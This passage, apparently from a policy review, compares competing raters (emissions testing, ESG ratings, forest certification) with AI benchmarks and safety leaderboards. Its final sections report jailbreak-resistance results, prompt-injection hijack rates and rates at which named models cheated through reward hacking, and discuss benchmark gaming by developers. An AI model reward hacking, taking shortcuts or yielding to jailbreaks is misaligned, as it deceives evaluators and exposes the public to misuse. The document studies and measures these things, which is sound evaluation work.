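*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, made a garage more lenient, but by less than the one before.

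Two further findings make it unlikely that cars in busy districts were simply cleaner. First, the effect was greater for cars built before 1996, whose results were easiest to manipulate. These cars took a tailpipe test, which a dishonest mechanic could beat by testing a cleaner car instead. For newer cars, the state introduced a test that reads the car's own computer. Second, garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to competition.

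New garages were the most lenient. They had few regular customers and could not offer an introductory price, so they had little besides leniency to attract drivers. Competition also reduced the number of strict garages, so a driver who wanted an honest test would have had fewer places to go.

In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its vehicle emissions limit. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, and repairs are unlikely to explain all of those passes.

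These studies leave open what would happen without competition. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, provide some evidence from Chile, where a few companies dominate vehicle inspection. They find that misreporting emerges as soon as a second inspector competes for drivers. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and led to a substantial and permanent fall in emissions, without worsening service. Companies could still compete beforehand for the right to serve the market. This suggests that misreporting comes from competition for individual drivers rather than from private inspection itself.

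Bond investors want accurate ratings, so they have a motive to punish a careless agency, but drivers have little reason to want an accurate emissions test, since most of the pollution harms other people. In this respect, emissions testing is closer to the pedestrian stars in European crash tests, which also concern harm to people outside the car.

### Raters who disagree about companies' conduct

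Rival raters can cause problems even if none of them is lenient. Several firms rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record and sell the ratings mainly to investors. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six of these raters in *Aggregate Confusion*. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly.

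The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and split the disagreement into scope, measurement and weights. Scope is which categories a rater includes. One rater may count a company's lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is how a rater assesses a category. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weights are how much each category counts towards the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

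Agreeing on weights would therefore have fixed very little. Most of the disagreement came from raters reaching different conclusions about the same thing, such as a company's treatment of its workers. This was partly because a rater who thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories too.

Berg and colleagues worry that mixed signals about what to improve weaken companies' motive to improve at all. That inference is reasonable, although they measured how much raters disagree, not how companies respond. A company with six different scores can also advertise the best one. Investors who buy several ratings could notice this, but a casual reader of the company's annual report probably would not.

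Disagreement between raters has some value when they honestly differ about what good conduct is, but it is harder to defend when they are trying to measure the same thing.

### How an industry's forest standard became stricter

Forest certification is the best example of rival standards. Fischer and Lyon recount that Greenpeace, the World Wildlife Fund and other groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a global forest convention. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association, an industry body, started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility.

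Christine Overdevest, a sociologist, argues in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010) that public comparison pushed the timber industry's own schemes to become stricter, even though companies' move from a strict label to an easy one they had created looked like the start of a race to the bottom. The industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) began with companies reporting on their own conduct. Over the next decade or so it added independent audits, outside board members and rules for tracing wood, which brought it closer to the stricter Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) label.

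On her account, critics made progress because they could compare SFI, the industry scheme, with FSC and publicise the points on which SFI was weaker. Campaigners also pressured retailers. In 1999 Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, said it would favour certified wood, and at the time FSC had the stronger claim to its business. SFI had to answer the criticisms or risk losing large buyers.

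This contradicts Fischer and Lyon's simulations, in which the industry always loosened its standard when it faced a rival. The difference may arise because the campaign group in their model can only set a standard. They suggest that later work should also let it campaign against the industry's label and so reduce demand for it. In 2005, real campaign groups campaigned against the industry scheme with a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that compared it to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

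The improvement also seems to have had limits, since the advertisement appeared after SFI had been tightening its rules for years. Stricter rules and audits don't necessarily mean healthier forests, either. The evidence comes from one industry, and there is no similar industry where nobody made comparisons to check it against. SFI might therefore have raised its standards anyway as certification became a normal part of the timber trade. Still, the order of events fits Overdevest's explanation well, and SFI's changes addressed specific complaints.

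### Who paid, who watched and who compared

| Case | Who paid the rater | Who watched the rater | Public comparison | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | The company rated | Investors, who may wait years for a default | Of ratings, but accuracy emerges slowly | Higher and less informative ratings, though disputed |
| Car emissions | The driver | The state, through audits | Little sign of it | More passes |
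| Company conduct | Mostly investors | Investors, with no agreed result to check against | Mostly by researchers | Wide disagreement |
| Forests | The forest owner or timber company | Campaign groups and large retailers | Yes, rule by rule | The industry standard became stricter |

These studies only partly support the idea that producers shouldn't pay the people who judge them. Competition helped among analysts whom investors pay. But it also seems to have helped in forest audits, which forest owners pay for, and in insurer ratings, which insurers generally pay for. Investors pay for most ratings of company conduct, yet the raters still disagree.

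It seems to matter more whether someone who wants an accurate judgement can tell good raters from bad ones. Campaign groups had the motive and expertise to read forestry standards closely, and retailers could act on their findings. Customers at New York garages were unlikely to complain that the test was too easy. The cases differ in many other ways, so this explanation is the most plausible one but has not been tested.

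### Steering a benchmark towards one's own strengths

AI developers may influence a shared benchmark as well as choose between benchmarks. Duan's footnote describes one form of influence, in which laboratories build tests for the hazards they already handle best. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) turns a similar idea into a formal argument.

They treat a benchmark score as an imperfect signal of a model's quality, which may include its safety. Each test item *j* carries a weight ω*ⱼ* in the score. Developer *i* can spend effort ℓ*ᵢ* on influencing the design of the benchmark, which changes the weight to

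ω*ⱼ* = ω*ⱼ*⁰ + λ ℓ*ᵢ* *a*ᵢⱼ

Here ω*ⱼ*⁰ is the weight without influence, *a*ᵢⱼ indicates whether the item favours the developer's comparative advantage, and λ measures how susceptible the design process is to influence. The developer's reward depends on its score, and it spends resources on influence, real improvements in quality and optimisation aimed only at the benchmark.

Their Proposition 5 is that developers have an incentive to steer a benchmark towards their own strengths whenever scores affect market access, regulation or reputation. The incentive grows as more depends on the score and as the design process becomes easier to influence. In the proof, developers use their influence to shift weight to items on which they do well, which raises their scores.

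Suppose Aspen starts at 60 on misuse and 50 on injection, while Birch starts at 50 and 60. With equal weights, both score 55 overall. If Aspen persuades the rater to give misuse four-fifths of the weight, Aspen scores 58 and Birch 52, although neither model has changed. If each overall point is worth $1 million to Aspen, it would pay up to $3 million for the new weights. To earn the same three points honestly under equal weights, Aspen would have to improve its misuse score by six points, which would cost $6 million.

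Now suppose a point on the combined score is worth $3 million. Under equal weights, each extra point on either test brings in $1.5 million, so Aspen works on misuse and Birch on injection, where each can improve for $1 million a point. After Aspen's intervention, a point on misuse is worth $2.4 million and a point on injection only $0.6 million. Birch switches to misuse, although improvement there costs it $2 million a point, and nobody works on injection. The intervention has made the two compete on misuse, where Aspen has lower costs, instead of specialising in different hazards.

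In this example, higher stakes also made honest work worthwhile, which it had not been before. Proposition 5 therefore does not imply that attaching more importance to a benchmark makes models less safe. The proposition also considers one developer at a time, but Birch could lobby for injection, and the two efforts might partly cancel out.

Esposito and Zhang think selecting items is a more common form of influence than adjusting weights. A benchmark's producer can decide which abilities and failures to test, and when to retire an item. The ESG results partly support this emphasis, since scope accounted for far more of the raters' disagreement than weights did. Developers can also leave a benchmark alone and publish only the results that make them look good.

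Esposito and Zhang model developers' incentives but do not measure how often developers act on them. The only data they analyse are on the pay of more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who do AI training and evaluation work. These data support a separate argument, that people who can write hard test questions are scarce, and do not show whether any developer has distorted a benchmark. Esposito and Zhang say most of the organisations behind leading benchmarks have ties of employment, funding or access to the developers they evaluate, which developers could use to influence the benchmarks, but they do not give a count of these organisations.

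As a remedy, they propose keeping the live test questions secret while publishing how the benchmark works, including who governs it, who writes the questions, how the producer checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. They also want the producer to be independent of the developers. The published details would give outsiders something to compare, as the forest campaigners had. This work would still need funding. Esposito and Zhang call for public money because, in their model, a private producer captures only part of a good benchmark's value to society and so invests too little in it.

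## Data from AI capability leaderboards

Among AI cases with a long record, public capability leaderboards are the closest to shared safety benchmarks. Developers have competed on them for several years, but the leaderboards rank models on abilities such as coding and mathematics, not safety.

Some of what happens on capability leaderboards may not carry over to safety benchmarks, because customers will pay for capability whether or not anyone ranks the models. On leaderboards where users vote, a model that refuses questionable requests may lose votes.

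### Lasting strengths

Raman and colleagues compared the predictions of their contest model with data from LM Arena, a website where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LM Arena uses these votes to calculate an Elo rating for each model, the system used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues used the eight categories available since 2024: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, conversations with several turns, and English.

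To find a developer's capability profile at a given time, they took its highest-rated model and split the rating in each category into four parts:

rating = overall average + developer's general level + category's general level + remainder

The remainders make up the profile. Suppose Aspen is rated 1,400 in coding and 1,360 in creative writing, while Birch is rated 1,340 in both. The overall average is 1,360. Aspen's ratings average 20 points above that, and coding ratings average 10 points above it, so Aspen's predicted coding rating is 1,390. Its actual rating is 10 points higher, which gives a remainder of +10. The same calculation gives Aspen −10 in writing, and gives Birch −10 in coding and +10 in writing. Writing therefore counts as Birch's relative strength, even though Aspen is rated higher in it.

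Raman and colleagues found little sign of a profile common to all developers. The average similarity between two developers' profiles was −0.048, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). When they shuffled the ratings among developers at random, the average was −0.051.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the method subtracts whatever the developers have in common. If every developer put more effort into coding, the general level for coding would rise and the remainders would stay the same. The comparison therefore cannot show whether leaderboards have led all developers to focus on the same skills, but it can show which developers resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong in following instructions and handling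 longer queries and relatively weak in English.

In 29 of the 104 pairs of a developer and a category, the remainder had the same sign in every quarter. For example, Anthropic was always below its predicted rating in English, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, was always above its predicted rating in creative writing. If a coin toss had decided each sign every quarter, probably no pair would have kept the same sign throughout. But some persistence would occur without any strategy, because a developer's best model can remain its best for several quarters, and its successor often shares much of its training.

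The remainders grew at first and later shrank, so developers have recently become less specialised. The same data suggest that developers keep working on their weak categories, so a lasting strength is not yet a niche.

### Catching up

Raman and colleagues examined 106 occasions on which a new model replaced a developer's highest-rated one. They limited this part of the analysis to the 12 developers with at least four such changes. For each category, they compared how far the old model trailed the best rival with how much the new model improved on the old one.

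The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so developers improved by 4.8 points more when they were 10 points further behind. The estimate adjusts for each developer's usual improvement in each category and for the category's overall improvement that quarter. If Aspen is usually 20 points behind in mathematics but was 40 points behind before its latest release, it would gain about 9.6 points more than usual. The coefficient does not mean that developers close 48% of every gap, because the leader keeps improving too.

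The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and stronger for releases in 2026 (0.85) than in 2025 (0.46). It was strongest among weaker models but still present among strong ones.

Luck in the votes could produce a similar pattern. If a model's mathematics rating is low by bad luck, the model appears far behind and its successor appears to improve a lot. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes randomly in half and rated the same models on each half. Any "catching up" between the halves had to be luck, and it came to about 0.10. Luck in the votes therefore seems too small to explain the result, although the split votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

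A gap can be large because the developer's own model is weak or because a rival's is strong. Raman and colleagues separated the two and found that the developer's own weakness mattered. When a developer's model was 10 points weaker than usual in a category, its next model was only about 3.6 points weaker than usual. A stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model (estimated effect −0.08, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.31 to 0.15).

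The leaderboard data are at best weak evidence of a race. They show developers fixing their own weaknesses, which customer complaints alone could explain. They are not strong evidence against a race either, because all the developers face much the same leading rival at any one time, which leaves little variation to learn from, and a developer may be competing with the model it expects a rival to release next.

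### Smaller gaps and wider usage

The leading models' ratings have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-rated model and the 10th-ranked one shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the models closing the gap did not all come from the same few companies.

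Part of the narrowing may come from the leaderboard listing more models, which brings the tenth-place score closer to the top score even if nobody has caught up. Voters may also struggle to tell strong models apart on everyday requests. Still, the pattern is quite unlike Shaked and Sutton's market, where the follower stays well behind on purpose.

Raman and colleagues then examined usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. Models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader handled 70% of the text. Usage also became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026, as the effective number of models in use rose 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold.

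The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers each have a quarter of the market, the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 1.9.

A wider spread of usage could mean that customers pick different models for different jobs, which would fit niche specialisation, or that the models have become so alike that customers choose by price. OpenRouter handles only part of AI usage, and some of its traffic goes through software that selects a model automatically. Its customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may spread their business more widely than others do.

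Raman and colleagues do not attribute these patterns to leaderboards, because competition and model development change together. LM Arena rates all the leading developers, so there is no unrated group to compare them with. In American crash tests, the untested passenger's side provided that comparison. Published research, staff changing employers and better computer chips could all have helped weaker developers catch up without any leaderboard.

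### The tests developers choose to report

LM Arena treats every model alike, but developers choose which test results to include in their release announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied those choices in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, lists the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025.

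The developers had few benchmarks in common. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common in 16.0%.

Some of this fragmentation is harmless. Some of the models generate images, audio or video, and a speech test would be no use for a coding model. Developers also had little time to adopt tests published late in 2025. But even developers that used the same test disagreed about what it measured. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Elsewhere, developers listed it under reasoning or the use of software tools, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

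Of the benchmarks, 36 were wholly or partly written by a developer that reported its own results on them. OpenAI reported results on 10 of its own. This fits Duan's worry that laboratories will build tests for what they already do well, but a developer may also write a test because none exists for a new ability.

Public criticism of a test did not seem to discourage developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions in announcements came after that report. July is just past the middle of the year, so this is roughly the share one would expect if the criticism had made no difference.

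None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety, bias or potential harm. Developers usually put such results in model cards, the technical documents that describe how a model was built and tested, and Baack and colleagues left these out of their analysis. Developers therefore report safety results, but not where they advertise. A company using its safety scores to win customers would probably have mentioned them there.

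### Who writes the best-known tests

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, seem at first to contradict this picture of fragmentation. They estimated each published benchmark's influence from how often researchers cite it and how many users have marked it as a favourite on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They then divided that influence among the institutions whose researchers wrote the benchmark.

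Three institutions held about 49% of the influence, and the top one held 31%. By comparison, the top model producer made only about 17% of the models in the data. Three countries, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, produced 83% of the benchmarks.

Influence is probably concentrated, but the degree is uncertain because the paper's figures are not fully consistent. The paper reports a sum of squared shares of about 0.04, but a single share of 31% would contribute almost 0.10 by itself. The researchers also used a language model to identify each author's employer, which may have introduced errors.

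Both findings can be true because the studies count different things. Suppose ten developers each announce one model, and each reports the same mathematics test plus two tests that nobody else reports. Of the 21 tests, 20 (95%) appear in only one announcement each. Yet a reader can compare all ten models on mathematics, and whoever wrote that test has a great deal of influence.

Researchers and developers also favour different tests. None of the ten best-connected benchmarks in Cebrian and colleagues' network is among the 15 most popular in developers' announcements. The ten include TrustLLM, which tests trustworthiness, and a test of whether models are helpful, honest and harmless. The network counts links to authors and institutions, so a benchmark with hundreds of authors ranks high even if few people use it. Still, a safety test can evidently be well known among researchers without any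 developer advertising its score.

Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how a single test comes to dominate. In their simulation, popular tests attract more users, overused tests put some users off, and new tests appear from time to time. One test dominated when almost no new tests appeared, but even a low rate of new tests prevented this. Making users dislike overused tests more had little effect. If that is right, a steady supply of alternatives is a bigger obstacle to a common safety benchmark than users tiring of the old one. But the simulation is very simple, and the influence of real benchmarks has stayed concentrated despite the many new tests.

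### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise its score under shared rules by choosing carefully what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes private testing on LM Arena, in which a developer tests several variants of a model before release and publishes only the best result.

Suppose Aspen tests ten equally good variants, and luck in the votes shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points too high. Birch tests only one variant, so its rating will on average be accurate. A 15-point lead over an equally good model implies winning only about 52% of comparisons, but it could raise a model several places where ratings are close together.

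The bonus disappears if the rater discards the old votes and collects new ones after release. If the variants really differ, choosing the one voters prefer is an improvement by LM Arena's standard, although they may prefer it because it flatters them. Developers could use the same trick on a safety test that runs each model only a few times. A rater could prevent this by publishing the score of every variant a developer submits.

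Private testing could also affect the catch-up results. Raman and colleagues' correction for luck assumes that rating errors average zero, but they would not for variants that developers picked for their high ratings.

### Keeping the questions secret

Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore what other effects this secrecy might have. The simulation contains six developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, several kinds of funder and, by the end, 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark measures a mix of six abilities, one of which is safety. Over 40 rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Language models make the developers' decisions in some runs, and simple rules do in others.

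Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely match what that benchmark measures. When they made all 13 benchmarks private, the gap shrank on ten but widened on the three that tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs with language models.

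This happens because the private questions in the simulation test a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose a clinical test is meant to be 65% medical knowledge and 35% general reasoning, and a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning, for an overall score of 0.605. If the private questions turn out to be half knowledge and half reasoning, the overall score rises to 0.65, although the model is no better at medicine.

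When the private questions had the same mix as the public ones, no stable pattern appeared. The result therefore applies to secret questions that don't match their description, not to secrecy itself. Esposito and Zhang propose publishing how a benchmark works while hiding its questions, which would help only if someone independent could check that the questions match the published description.

Secrecy also had little effect on what the simulated developers worked on. In the rule-based runs, more than 90% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same abilities differently. Dave and colleagues present all these results as a source of hypotheses. Some of the results depend on which customers' satisfaction is counted. Among customers who care a lot about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks switch between shrinking and widening.

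### How weights steer effort

Most benchmarks simply average their items, as if each were equally important. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask what weights a benchmark designer should choose, given that a developer will put its effort wherever the score rises most cheaply. In the simplest case, with one item and one way of improving it, the best weight is

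*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*)

Here *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily the developer can improve on it, *s* is how much results vary by chance, and *r* is how much the developer dislikes risk. If results do not vary by chance, the best weight is *w*, however hard the item is to improve.

Suppose a safety test has two items that developers improve by separate kinds of work. Politely refusing an obvious weapons request has a value of 1 and an improvability of 4. Not sabotaging a long task has a value of 4 and an improvability of 1. In the model, improvement on an item equals its weight times its improvability. If both items have a weight of 1, the developer improves refusals by 4 and sabotage avoidance by 1, and society gains 5.5 net of effort. If the weights match the values, the developer improves both by 4 and society's net gain is 10. Equal weights here lead the developer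 to neglect the more important hazard because the other is easier to fix.

The best weights change when chance affects the scores. If *rs* is 1 for both items, the best weight for refusals falls only from 1 to 0.8, but the best weight for sabotage falls from 4 to 2. A developer that dislikes risk is reluctant to invest in something difficult when the result may not show up in its score, and the designer has to allow for this.

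Haupt and colleagues estimated these quantities for a standard set of capability questions. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers was the cheapest way to improve on 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) on 35.4%, and more basic training on 14.3%. Questions in the last group typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those in the first. Scoring models by a plain average would therefore encourage developers to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix. Some tests were much noisier than others, even after an adjustment for difficulty.

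These estimates come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and they show what improvement would require rather than how any developer responded to a benchmark. The measure of social value is also narrow, since it reflects which tasks 1,500 workers would like AI to take over or help with and leaves out safety. To apply the formula to safety, a rater would have to decide how much worse sabotage is than a missed refusal, which leaderboard data cannot determine. The rater could make the sabotage test less noisy by running it more often, but this would not remove the differences between training runs.

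## Common safety tests of AI models

Developers leave safety scores out of their release announcements, but outsiders have recently started running the same safety tests on many leading models. When Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced a common set of safety tests, the best-known capability results were fairly standardised, but safety results largely were not. Several raters have since published rankings, and they do not always put the same developers on top.

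### Jailbreaks on four leading models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares the leading models of four developers. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The five fields were chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an expert.

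| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Chance cannot explain these differences. A model that resisted all 1,000 random attacks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%, but Gemini's rate was 1.8% and Grok's was 6.3%. In a sample that people also labelled, the automated judge missed about 24% of the successful attacks. That miss rate is too low for hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the two stronger models to have gone undetected.

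The dollar figures are less reliable because they assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and presumably depend on what each developer charges for queries. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound because the search found nothing. The gap with the two strongest models is more than a hundredfold for Grok and at least fiftyfold for Gemini.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies reports that the institute's testers jailbroke every system they tried. So although Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than their rivals against common attacks, a determined expert might still get past their safeguards.

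FAR.AI has working relationships with the companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for frontier developers before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both FAR.AI and Gray Swan among one developer's outside testers. This work depends on access that companies give voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. However, FAR.AI ran its comparison with access available to any paying customer, and it published results that embarrassed two large developers.

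### Attackers can choose the weakest model

Someone who wants help with a weapon can try another model if the first one refuses. If two of four models were weakly defended, an attacker who tried the four in random order would need to try 1.7 models on average to find a weak one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that some attackers might give up or attract attention while searching, so every well-defended model still helps a little.

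The cheapest jailbreak on FAR.AI's list costs about $58 to find and works on xAI's Grok. The lowest cost would rise to $278 if only xAI fixed its model, and would not change if only Google fixed Gemini. It would rise above $14,000 only if both companies fixed their models.

Niche specialisation is therefore a poor outcome for misuse. When Aspen specialised in preventing misuse and Birch in resisting injection, Birch's misuse score stayed at 50. An attacker free to use either model would choose Birch, so the public would gain almost nothing from Aspen's work on misuse. In the safety race, the lower of the two misuse scores rose to 80.

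Prompt injection differs from misuse because the customer chooses the model. A bank that picks Birch's agent benefits from Birch's high injection score, even if Aspen's agent is easy to hijack. Specialisation can therefore protect customers reasonably well while leaving the public exposed to misuse.

FAR.AI tested only hosted models, which developers run on their own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, so stronger defences on hosted models may lead some attackers to switch to open-weight ones. How much this matters depends on whether open-weight models can give them useful help.

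### A minimum standard made from rivals' defences

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. It lists common kinds of jailbreak and requires that no known or easily discovered version reliably get a model to give dangerous help in the five fields. Developers can choose their own defences, but Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, such as separate filters on requests and replies and a monitor on the model's reasoning, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

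Timm and colleagues set the standard so that developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several already use. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers have learned to stop, though one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

This is a safety floor based on what competitors have achieved, so a large developer can't easily argue that meeting it is technically impossible. Cost is a better objection. Anthropic introduced layered defences in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and both have worked on them for more than a year. A smaller company may not be able to afford that much work, although it can copy methods that the leaders had to invent. Developers of open-weight models have a harder problem, because users can remove any filter that is separate from the model.

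The standard also depends on leading developers continuing to publish their methods. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their next improvements secret, FAR.AI could not fairly say that other developers knew how to match them.

For now, the test gives the two leaders little reason to compete with each other, because neither had a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. Harder attacks might reveal a difference between the two, but they would also make it less clear that the standard is a minimum.

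### Different leaders on different tests

Gray Swan's tracker covers how agents behave as well as what they refuse. Its first results, from December 2026, suggest that Google is specialising. OpenAI and Anthropic led the test of cheating (reward hacking), while Google led the test of hidden instructions. The figures come from Whitehead, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* and the Gemini 4 cheating scores mentioned earlier.

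| Developer | Runs in which the model cheated | Hijacked within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | Among the best |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% | Close behind Google |
| Google DeepMind | Two Gemini 4 models: 8.0% and 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.5% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7: 50.9% | – |
| Nvidia | Among the worst | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |
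| Moonshot | Among the worst | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64.7% |

Google appears specialised mostly because the scores being compared come from different models. Its very poor cheating score is for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from an earlier generation and a cheaper line, while its excellent scores on hidden instructions are for Gemini 4. The better of the two Gemini 4 cheating scores, 8.0%, is within the 0.7% to 9.5% range that Gray Swan gives for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

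Noise could explain some of the smaller gaps. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore differ mainly because of a single scenario. But Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 44 points worse than the weaker of the two Gemini 4 models, which is equivalent to cheating every time in 11 more scenarios.

Compared with their main rivals, the Gemini 4 models still seem somewhat better at resisting hidden instructions than at avoiding cheating. Google may have put more work into resisting hidden instructions because it wants agents to read people's email and search the web. But its lead on hidden instructions is small. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, an Austrian news report, groups the top models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the best at resisting them.

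The FAR.AI and Gray Swan results look more like vertical differentiation than niches. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near the top on every test described so far. xAI did worst on FAR.AI's test and was near the bottom on cheating. Nvidia and Moonshot, whose tested models are open-weight, did badly on both of Gray Swan's tests.

Other raters do not fully agree. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a monthly ranking from a company that sells computer security products, placed Grok 4.7 third in one edition, behind two Claude models, with a security score of 93.31. The same model cheated in half of its runs on Gray Swan's test. It may resist attackers well and still take shortcuts when nobody is attacking it.

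Earlier comparisons also found that how models rank on safety depends on the test. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found significant differences between models and between kinds of hazard. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, and neither company's models did better on every test.

### Scoring harmless requests too

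A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would have no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. The ranking does not measure how many harmless requests a model refuses, so a developer could improve its position by making its model refuse all questions about biology, including those from students and doctors.

In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own. That test checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common tricks. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

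Suppose refusals count for two-thirds of the score. A model that refuses everything gets 100 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, for a total of 67. A model that gets 90 on each has a total of 90. If only refusals counted, the useless model would win by 100 to 90.

When it launched in December 2026, the index covered 56 models but only a narrow range of harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Customers disagree less about the harms the index covers, so a single grade makes more sense here than it did for health insurance. But the index does not yet cover malicious use of an agent's tools, so Aspen could score very well while its agents remained easy to hijack.

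The index and Gray Swan's tracker are not entirely independent. They launched on the same day, and Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on most of the tracker's benchmarks, also worked with Artificial Analysis and Microsoft on the list of risks that accompanied the index. Gray Swan supported that list too. Nvidia did very poorly on hidden instructions, which suggests that its money and help did not lead Gray Swan to score it favourably.

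The same testing rules can also affect proprietary and open-weight models differently. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, but runs open-weight models without them. This is realistic, because an attacker could also run an open-weight model without filters. However, a poor score for an open-weight model may reflect the missing filters as much as the model's training.

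MLCommons runs another common test, AILuminate, which gives chat models grades such as "Poor". MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium whose members include AI companies. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that there is substantial uncertainty in the grades and that the test uses single artificial prompts rather than sustained conversations.

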